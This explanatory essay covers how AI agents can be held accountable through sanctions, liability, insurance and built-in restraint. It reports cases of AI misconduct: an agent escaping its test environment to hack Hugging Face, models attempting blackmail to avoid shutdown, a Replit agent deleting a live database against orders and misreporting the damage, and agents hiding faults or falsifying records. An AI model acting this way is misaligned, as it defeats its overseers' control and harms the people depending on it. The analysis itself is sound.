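The designer would do better to build the agent to avoid the harm itself, which is just as large when nobody discovers it. But this restrains the agent through its design and no longer depends on punishing it. A sanction could also work indirectly, by taking away something the agent needs for its task, which is the idea behind proposals to give agents property.

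The sum is a simplification for people, and even more so for LLM agents, whose goals come from training and instructions rather than a written formula. Their training data also contain a lot of human writing about punishment, so an agent might behave cautiously under a threat that could not hurt it. Only experiments can settle how often this happens.

### Predicting a consequence and bearing it

In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory uses "accountability asymmetry" to describe a mismatch between humans and machines. When an AI agent acts, the consequences fall on the people and institutions responsible for it, not on the component that chose the action. DeBardeleben gives an example from scientific computing, in which an agent must fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. The agent could loosen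 the accuracy settings or remove the diagnostic that reveals the fault, and the simulation would then finish with a worthless result. A human scientist tempted by the same shortcut knows that it could end their career. If the agent takes it, the laboratory investigates and changes the software, but the agent had no career at risk when it made the choice.

DeBardeleben argues that predicting a consequence is different from bearing it, so a more capable agent that foresees the damage would not necessarily solve this problem. An agent may correctly predict that looser settings will hide a fault and choose them anyway, if its objective rewards finishing the job strongly enough. Better prediction makes agents safer in many ordinary cases, but with the wrong objective it can also help them find shortcuts whose harm appears later. In the strike example, an agent could accurately forecast the number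 of civilian deaths and still rank the strike first.

In July 2026 an agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. On DeBardeleben's reading, the agent was still working on its assignment and kept looking for solutions to the test after the barriers around it had failed. People had told it to pursue advanced attacks and had weakened its tendency to refuse them. The two companies bore the embarrassment and did the repair work.

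DeBardeleben argues that institutions trust a human operator partly because the operator has something to lose, and that this reason is missing for an agent. DeBardeleben does not claim that people are reliable and machines are not, and expects AI systems to outperform many people at many tasks. Other reasons for trust may take the place of having something to lose, as testing and built-in limits do for a protective relay. DeBardeleben wants similar engineering around agents, including a rule that the process proposing an action should not be the only one to approve it.

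DeBardeleben thinks designers could in principle remove the asymmetry by giving an agent an interest in its own survival or reputation, but warns that such an agent might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its authority. An agent that stood to lose its permissions after a mistaken strike would have a reason to describe the dead as fighters. Officers can have the same motive, and an army can respond by having someone else investigate. That is less reliable if the agent also controls the records.

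Some evidence already supports this worry. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, although nobody had trained them to value survival. The usual explanation is that almost any goal is harder to achieve after a shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Strengthening this tendency to make a system more careful would be risky if the system controlled weapons or a power grid.

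### An experiment with punishment

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested whether sanctions deter AI agents. They built a simulated town with ten inhabitants, modelled on an earlier simulation, Emergence World. In that simulation, a population of agents running on Grok, Elon Musk's family of language models, had turned violent and died out within four days. The researchers used Grok again as the hardest case. Each agent had a character profile and took one turn per simulated hour, choosing among 39 tools. Four of these were crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

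Research on people suggests that certainty of being caught deters more than severity of punishment, so the experimenters varied the certainty. In one version, reports of a crime succeeded about as often as reports to the police do in New South Wales, which for intimidation is 48.6% of the time. In the other, every accurate report could be proven from a signed record of every action. A proven report brought an immediate sanction. Victims and witnesses could report from anywhere. The experimenters ran each version five times for two simulated days.

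The agents committed 154 crimes in the first version and 118 in the second, where proof was certain. One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of these 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The offender committed another crime after 49 of the sanctions, with a median delay of one simulated hour. Seven of the eight exceptions came in the last hours of a run, when there was little time left to reoffend. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes in the first version and only 11 in the second.

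The results may not show that AI agents ignore punishment, because a perfectly calculating human criminal would have kept offending too. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an act of intimidation earned the offender 80 points of influence, which raised its pay, while a proven report took away 210. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 0.33 × 210 = 69 points even with certain proof, and about 34 with ordinary proof. Both are less than the 80 points gained. A proper test would have needed a penalty above about 240 points, or more reports.

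Another result suggests that Anchor was not calculating at all. In an earlier study in the same town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed the effects of influence in some runs. Crime fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict. An agent with that instruction had little reason to avoid sanctions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that deterrence may depend more on what an agent is told it wants than on what happens to it.

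This evidence is narrow. Every agent ran on the same Grok model, a version without extended reasoning, and the sanctions result comes mostly from one character. The experimenters ran each version five times and did not test for statistical significance. The fall in crime among the other nine agents may have come from their instructions, which stated in one version that a reported crime "is always proven" and in the other only that it might be. The experimenters also had an interest in the outcome, since two of them designed the record-keeping system under test and all three designed the rules that run on it. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

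Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a contrary result from *Law in Silico*, in which agents that perceived harsher punishments committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions. So some agents can respond to a threat described to them, but an officer would be unwise to rely on this, since a change of model or a few words in a profile might remove the effect. Blocking the four criminal tools in the simulated town was much more dependable, and no crime occurred in any of the eight runs where they were blocked.

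### Responsibility without punishment

People often behave better when they know a task is theirs, even if nobody threatens them. AI agents may do the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. A missed case was fatal, so the agents' choice between the two goals showed how much weight they gave to safety.

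Teams often gave it less weight than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team. The project manager had divided the program into eight parts, and the agents writing them tended to stay within their own part. They were less likely to test the whole program or to fix a danger they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding that bystanders are slower to help in an emergency when others are present.

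The experimenters then tried several remedies. In one, the manager named one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and free to change any part of it. Across the models tested, detection rose by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, or about seven more of the 28 septic patients in the test. That roughly closed the gap between the team and a single agent. In a statistical analysis, more testing, more discovery of harm and more attempts to fix it accounted for about three quarters of the gain. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did having agents review each other's work.

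One agent, the safety lead, now had both a clear duty and the power to carry it out, though it faced no penalty if it failed. This corresponds to active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish from blame. A headquarters could likewise make one agent responsible for checking every proposed strike against a list of hospitals and schools, and give it the power to block any strike.

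The safety lead gave uneven results on two of the five models when used alone, and it worked most reliably together with a written safety specification. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the difference on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. The instruction's effect also seems to depend on what the agent already tends to do. Anthropic trains its models to avoid harm, and naming a lead restored roughly the care that a single agent would have taken, so it might achieve little with an agent like Anchor.

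### Giving agents something to lose

Some legal scholars want to make punishment work by changing what agents own. Arbel and colleagues argue that an AI agent already adapts to obstacles, for example by trying another tool when one fails. It should therefore also respond to a legal penalty that would set back its goals, provided it knows about the penalty. It need not be conscious or care about the law. They argue for punishing agents directly because owners cannot watch everything their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, there would be reason to punish the employee as well as the company, because the employee could have prevented the crime by not committing it.

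A penalty must reach the right target, which is hard to identify when software is easy to copy. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults programs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one decided to do this. The law needs what Arbel and colleagues call "thin identity", a link from each action to a human owner. Punishing the agent itself also requires "thick identity", a way of sorting programs into lasting units that each have coherent goals.

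They explain the second requirement with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishment cannot deter Betty. If both are content as long as either of them succeeds, one can go to prison while the other carries on. Copies of an AI agent that share a goal are like this second pair. Suppose an army runs fifty copies of a targeting agent and deletes the one that mistook irrigation pipes for weapons. The deletion does not deter the remaining copies, because it does not set back their goal, and it does not rid the army of bad decision-makers, because the remaining copies share the error.

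Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate, so that a court could trace the act to the company. A fine would leave every program in the company with fewer resources, however many copies there were. The agents in charge would then have a reason to admit only programs that shared their goals, and badly run A-corps would go bankrupt. The design aims to restore both deterrence and Taleb's filter.

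This is a promising answer to copying in ordinary commerce, where harms are frequent and a company can pay for them. It is much weaker for irreversible decisions. A company with assets of $1 million can lose only $1 million, even if it kills a thousand people, and bankruptcy removes a bad operator only after a disaster. The plan also relies on agents guarding their resources. Arbel and colleagues see this tendency as a means of controlling agents, though they acknowledge that others regard it as a source of danger. It could equally give an agent a reason to evade control.

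Several technical proposals would instead require a deposit. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could forfeit computing time when they break a contract, lose future work through a public record of failures, or wait for payment until someone has verified the result. It leaves the detailed design to later work. In *AgentCity* (2026), the deposit for a high-risk task is about 3.76 times the task's value. Small operators could not afford this, so the paper proposes letting agents pool their deposits. Pooling makes the scheme affordable by spreading the losses, but this also weakens the penalty for any one careless agent.

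According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a larger deposit can make cheating more attractive if locking up the money costs enough. Suppose a deposit of 100 could have earned 10 a year elsewhere. After ten years, an honest agent has given up 100 in earnings, as much as a cheat forfeits at once. Setting a deposit also requires someone to put a price on the task. This might be possible for a short power interruption, using prices from an electricity market, but no multiple of a contract's value measures the deaths of nine farm workers.

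Insurance could pay victims far more than an agent's own savings could, but it moves the loss away from whoever caused it. An insurer might offset this by testing the agent, charging more for dangerous uses and refusing to cover some of them. The insurer and the company paying the premiums would then hold the stake.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest case for making an agent a legal person. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could face sanctions even if it had no vote and nobody believed it was conscious. The model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies. A court might similarly seize the funds of an agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers and kept running after its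 owner died.

The ship analogy is persuasive for agents whose owners a court cannot find. A targeting agent or a grid controller has an obvious owner, the army or the electricity company, with far more money than the agent would have. Making the agent a legal person in these cases would add a poorer defendant and might help the organisation behind it shift the blame.

### Correction in place of punishment

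According to a slogan apparently taken from an old IBM presentation, a computer can never be held accountable. Masley argues the opposite in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, on the grounds that social punishment is only a means of improving behaviour, and often a poor one. Companies have better means with computers, because they can record everything a system does, rewrite it at the first sign of trouble or replace it. To monitor and correct an employee as thoroughly, a company would have to watch them constantly and alter their brain directly.

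Masley's main example is a self-driving Waymo taxi that ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley roughly estimates that human drivers kill 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many drive away before anyone can identify them. The taxi carries its company's name and has cameras on all sides. Although copying makes a machine harder to punish, it also means that one correction can improve every car in the fleet.

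This argument is strong for errors that are frequent, visible and individually small. A grid operator could let an agent make thousands of minor adjustments and correct it whenever one went wrong. But correction, like punishment, comes after the event, and unlike punishment it carries no threat that might prevent the first disaster. A taxi fleet can provide near misses to learn from over millions of miles, whereas a military headquarters may have few strikes whose results anyone has checked. Engineers also cannot be sure what an AI agent has learned from a correction. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to training a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but still consider the bedroom acceptable.

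Masley also relies on skin in the game, but at the level of the company. The taxi company has a strong reason to fix its cars because even minor bad publicity could cost it a lot of money. Without that pressure, people might not correct a machine even if they could. An army that classifies its records may face much less pressure of this kind.

### Leaders who risk little

People who decide to use military force often have less to lose than the comparison so far has assumed. Seliger (2018), reviewing Taleb's *Skin in the Game*, notes that enlisted soldiers and junior officers risk death, while generals are less exposed than they were before the Korean War. Politicians who authorise a war are usually safer still. Taleb and Sandis endorse the American campaigner Ralph Nader's proposal that those who vote for war, or their relatives, should face conscription. They also observe that shame restrains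 officials better in a small town than in a large bureaucracy, where it is harder to see who made a mistake.

If a distant commander already approves hundreds of targets at little personal risk, handing part of that work to an AI agent removes less restraint than comparing a machine with an accountable officer would suggest. But the commander can still lose a career or face a court for knowingly ordering a crime, and may feel guilt whatever the law decides. If existing stakes are weak, that is also a better reason to strengthen them than to do without them. Taleb and Sandis suggest changing the system so that errors do less damage when nobody can be made to share the risk.

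Replacing soldiers with machines spares the people who now bear the greatest physical risk, which is a large benefit to them and their families. But the people under attack would face the same danger as before, and a government that expects none of its soldiers to die has one less reason to hesitate before using force.

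## Can people and companies bear the consequences instead?

A company that expects to bear the consequences of an AI agent's mistakes has a reason to build and run it more carefully, even though the agent itself loses nothing. In 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although its user had told it not to touch live data. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) reports that the agent also wrongly told the user that the deletion could not be rolled back. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test systems from live ones and add a planning-only mode. Such pressure affects an agent's conduct indirectly, through people who can alter the agent or its access.

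### Who can change what

In the control room example, the developer of the language model decided how to train it and which requests it should refuse. The electricity company decided which breakers the agent can open and how many engineers watch it. The engineer on shift can refuse or cancel a command, if there is time. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If the agent cuts off power to a hospital, that is probably the electricity company, which could have withheld access to the hospital's supply line at almost no cost. But only the developer can retrain a model that has learned to hide failed commands.

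Liability achieves little if the person who pays cannot change anything or does not know what happened. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that one agent may combine a model, tools and data from several companies, and that another company may hold the logs a supervisor needs.

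Contracts can also shift losses to customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses an AI agent causes. This gives them a reason to limit what the agent can spend, but they cannot correct the model.

### Fault, defects and dangerous activities

Under fault liability, a victim must show that somebody was careless and that this caused the harm. Jake Moffatt did so in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded him C$812. Medsker and Virmani note how favourable the circumstances were, with one victim, one obvious cause and a tribunal able to hear the case. The cause of harm is harder to trace when an agent has taken hundreds of steps through several companies' software, and a court may not know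 what precautions a reasonable operator would take with such a new technology.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Porcaro would extend it to advanced AI because some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever precautions a developer takes. An operator that pays for every accident has a reason to consider whether to use an agent at all, whereas under fault liability it can ignore the accidents that careful use would still cause. But the operator might give up an agent that prevents more blackouts than it causes, because the people spared a blackout don't pay the operator anything.

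Product liability lies between these rules. The victim need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must show that the product was defective. If an agent opens the wrong breaker and a patient at home dies when a ventilator stops, the patient's family would have to show that the agent was defective.

| Rule | What the family must prove | When the company pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | The company was careless, and this caused the death | It took reasonable care |
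| Product liability (EU version) | The agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and this caused the death | The agent was safe enough, or nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the death | Something else caused it |

The requirement that a product be defective matters more for AI agents than for most products. If an agent makes fewer switching errors than human engineers do, the company can argue that one fatal error does not make it defective. Product liability therefore does not guarantee payment for every death, although people often describe it as liability without fault.

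### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product, which was previously in doubt. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too. Neither can use a contract to avoid liability to the victim.

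The directive also makes cases easier to prove. If the family presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose its evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that its claim is likely right. The company can rebut these presumptions. It generally cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if software or an update under its control caused the defect.

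A manufacturer does not have to pay if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Companies that make AI agents will probably rely on this defence often, because nobody yet has a reliable way to find every harmful tendency in a language model. Countries can remove the defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

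Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The patient's family could claim for the death, but a factory that lost a day's production could not. Hugging Face could not have claimed either, because it is a company and OpenAI was testing its agent, not selling it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how such incidents during testing revived demands for a separate law on AI liability. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

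The Parliament debated the matter again in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted a new law, while the centre-right thought the AI Act sufficient. The Act sets safety duties and lets regulators impose fines, which may prevent some harms. But the fines go to public funds, so the Act does not resolve the complaint that victims are left uncompensated.

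A directive does not bind private companies in a country until that country puts it into national law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August 2026, and twelve more countries had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its version in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Victims in a country that misses the deadline will have to rely on its older rules until it passes the new law.

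### The law in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal statute. State and federal legislators introduced 1,080 AI-related bills in 2025, but most failed. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* describes judges applying ordinary common law instead. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida decided only that product liability claims over a chatbot could proceed against Character Technologies, though Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the ruling a game-changer. A bill summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would class AI systems as products nationwide and let victims sue in federal court.

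A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is testing existing law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group is seeking an order against further intrusions, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. At a Senate hearing the day after the suit was filed, Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a simpler rule: "if you break it, you pay for it". *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

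### Why armies and their suppliers often do not pay

Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over many negligent acts, but keeps the government's immunity for policy judgements, wartime combat and claims that arise abroad. The families of the nine farm workers killed in the irrigation pipes case would therefore have no claim under the act if the strike took place in a foreign war. The army might offer them a condolence payment, though the law would not require it to.

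Victims might sue the software company instead of the government. The main obstacle is a defence that the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. The manufacturer had built the hatch as the government required. The defence protects a supplier if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about the equipment's dangers. Without it, suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits back to the government, which would then pay for decisions over which it is immune from suit.

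The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) limits this protection. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted the bomber, suffered brain injuries and sued Fluor for negligent supervision. A lower court had barred such suits when they arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the army had neither ordered nor authorised Fluor's lax supervision. According to Freshfields, the dissenting judges worried that such cases could lead to cross-examination of commanders and disclosure of classified material.

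No court has yet decided how the *Boyle* defence applies to a targeting agent. If the company concealed that its software confuses pipes with rocket tubes, it would probably lose the defence. It could also be exposed to liability if it sold the army a stock product, or if the specifications did not mention the feature that failed. But if it disclosed the error rate and the army accepted it in writing, the defence might well succeed. The rule therefore gives suppliers a stronger reason to reveal faults than to repair them. It leaves the army to decide whether to accept those faults, which is reasonable, except that the army is also immune from the victims' claims.

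### When the harm is larger than the company

Even without immunity, an ordinary company, like an A-corp, can lose only what it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose an electricity company is worth $2 billion, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Better safeguards would cost $50 million a year and reduce the chance to 0.5%. A company that cares only about money will buy them if

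*reduction in risk* × *the smaller of the harm and its assets* > *cost*

Society saves 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million, which is twice the cost of the safeguards. The company saves only 0.5% of $2 billion, or $10 million, so it does not buy them.

| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Expected saving | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $20 billion | $100 million | Yes |
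| Company worth $2 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| Company worth $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 million | Only just |

These figures assume strict liability. Fault liability helps a little, because a company that buys the safeguards would owe nothing even if the disaster happened. Buying them would remove its entire 1% chance of losing $2 billion, a benefit worth $20 million. That is still less than the safeguards cost, but the company would now buy them if it were worth more than $5 billion, whereas under strict liability it would have to be worth more than $10 billion. The advantage disappears if courts cannot tell which safeguards a careful company should have had.

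The largest AI developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so the problem mainly concerns smaller developers and the organisations that use their agents. The power industry has faced it too. Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the biggest American utilities, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 when it faced an estimated $30 billion in claims over wildfires in California. Many victims received only part of what the company owed them.

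### Insurance and shared cover

A government could require the electricity company to insure against the full $20 billion. A fair annual premium would be 1% of that, or $200 million, falling to $100 million with the safeguards. Buying the safeguards would then gain the company $50 million a year. If it could not afford the premium, it would have to stop using the agent, which is the right result if the agent's benefits do not cover its risks.

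Insurance encourages the company to take care only if the insurer can check the safeguards. Otherwise the insurer will charge the same premium whether or not they exist, and the company will have less reason to take care than when its own $2 billion was at stake. Insurers also have few past disasters from which to estimate a 1% risk. And if many electricity companies use the same model, one fault could lead them all to claim in the same week, which insurers particularly want to avoid.

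American nuclear operators, by contrast, share the cost of a large accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each nuclear site buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Suppose twenty electricity companies agreed to share AI losses in a similar way, each paying up to $1 billion after a disaster. The victims could collect the full $20 billion. The careless company would save only $5 million by buying the safeguards, even less than before, but the other nineteen would together save $95 million, so they would have good reason to hire an inspector and expel members that failed the inspection. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants.

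Sharing losses is the most promising of these remedies for power and water systems, which have a limited number of known operators. It would be much harder among thousands of software companies that could not inspect one another. Nuclear operators share losses in return for a limit on their liability, which the act sets at the size of the pool. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost many times that amount, including the clean-up. The European directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers but does not require them to.

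Courts could also charge companies more while they can still pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, since the same agent could have reached something more dangerous than a company that hosts models. Courts would have to estimate how bad an accident might have been, which they are not used to doing. A regulator could avoid these estimates by requiring the $50 million safeguards, provided it knew which safeguards worked.

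### Blaming the nearest person

Consequences can also fall on the wrong person in the organisation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human operator may similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers. Medsker and Virmani apply the idea to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Its coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a fault, deleted and rebuilt a live system, which took down a service in mainland China for thirteen hours. Amazon attributed this to user error, because an engineer's permissions were too broad. That was partly fair, since narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, but it draws attention away from Amazon's approval rule, which required two people to agree to changes by human engineers and did not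 cover the agent.

The best-known example with a legal outcome is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability* describes how an Uber test car hit her at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The car's software had classified her alternately as a vehicle and an unknown object, then as a bicycle that would travel along the road, and it predicted a collision only about a second before impact. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

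Federal investigators concluded in 2019 that the immediate cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. They also criticised Uber's poor safety assessments and weak supervision of its drivers. The company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber in 2019. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber reached a confidential settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the death.

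Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so she was not entirely a scapegoat. But she could not restore the emergency brake, reprogram the car to expect pedestrians away from crossings, or reinstate the second crew member. Prosecutors charged the person with the fewest ways to prevent the next death. Uber faced other pressures, paying the settlement, losing permission to test in Arizona and selling its self-driving business in 2020. An engineer who has thirty seconds to cancel an agent's command could end up in Vasquez's position while being much less at fault.

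### Deaths and wars

Liability is a good substitute for a decision-maker's fear of punishment when the harm has a price and whoever pays can afford it and can change the agent. Most decisions about electricity supply meet these conditions. Liability can also remove bad operators, ideally before a disaster, because an operator that cannot get insurance has to stop. The premium gives some indication of how dangerous an agent is, since the insurer loses money if its estimate is wrong.

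When the harm is a death, a company may come to treat payments to the survivors as an ordinary expense. Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a fire its equipment started. The criminal penalty was about $4 million, and no executive went to prison. A larger penalty would have deterred the company more, but the money would have come from shareholders and customers, few of whom had any say in how it maintained its lines.

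In war, these substitutes mostly fail. An army cannot go bankrupt, and taxpayers fund any compensation it pays. Insurance policies commonly exclude war, as does the Price-Anderson Act. If an agent's mistaken proposal led to a strike that started a war between two states, the damages could exceed any compensation pool, and most victims would have no court where they could claim them. Suppliers may face more lawsuits after *Hencely*, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicts that they will reconsider their prices. Higher prices might make an army buy fewer agents, but they would not make an officer more reluctant to approve a particular strike.

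## Can moral restraint be built into an AI agent?

An officer may hold back from a strike even if no court or newspaper would ever hear of it. The officer may doubt that the building is a weapons store. They may believe that it is a weapons store and that the strike would be lawful, but want to spare the people inside. Or they may refuse the order because it is criminal. Doubt, mercy and refusal to commit a crime can each save lives without any threat of punishment, and a machine might be capable of one but not the others.

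### Doubt, mercy and refusal

The most famous case of doubt is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a control centre that received data from satellites watching for American missile launches. Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the system reported one launch, then five within minutes. Petrov told his commander that the system was giving false information. He was right, because a satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

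Petrov's reasons mostly concerned the equipment and how a nuclear war would begin. His training had led him to expect an all-out attack. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he told *The Washington Post*, in an account held by the National Security Archive. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that the small number of missiles was his main reason. He also did not completely trust the satellite system, which was fairly new, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017). Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, had not confirmed the launch, but it could detect missiles only some minutes after they took off, so the lack of confirmation was weak evidence at first.

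Petrov said he had no time to think about being responsible for a nuclear war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. He put the chances at "50/50", though he also spoke of a funny feeling in his gut. People often tell this as a story about conscience, and a film about that night shows him not wanting to be responsible for a war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, believes Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation anyway. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis takes the danger more seriously and says Petrov's protocols required him to report the launch up the chain of command. If so, a program that followed the protocols exactly would have passed on a warning of war.

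A better program could reproduce Petrov's doubt. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and only 1 in 100 attacks would begin with five missiles. Suppose also that on 1 peaceful night in 1,000 the satellites falsely report five missiles. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the alarm is real:

*odds* = (*chance of attack* × *chance that an attack looks like this*) ÷ (*chance of no attack* × *chance of such a false alarm*)

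The odds of a real attack are (0.0001 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9999 × 0.001), or about 1 in 1,000. Software can do this sum faster than a frightened officer if someone has given it the satellites' error rate, which is hard to know for a new system. The answer also depends heavily on the first figure, the chance of attack assumed before the warning. The Soviet leadership seems to have feared a surprise attack that autumn. If it had set the chance of attack that night at 1 in 10, the same evidence would have given roughly even odds, and the program would have needed another rule for what to do.

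Mercy is harder to reduce to a calculation. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, once declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, and a machine that obeyed the law perfectly would have fired. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but that a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow creature.

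Refusal can stop a crime that others have already begun. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked the villagers, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the group out. A few soldiers on the ground also refused to shoot, but many others took part.

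Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and need not shoot first to protect themselves. He cites an official survey of American troops in Iraq in 2006, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

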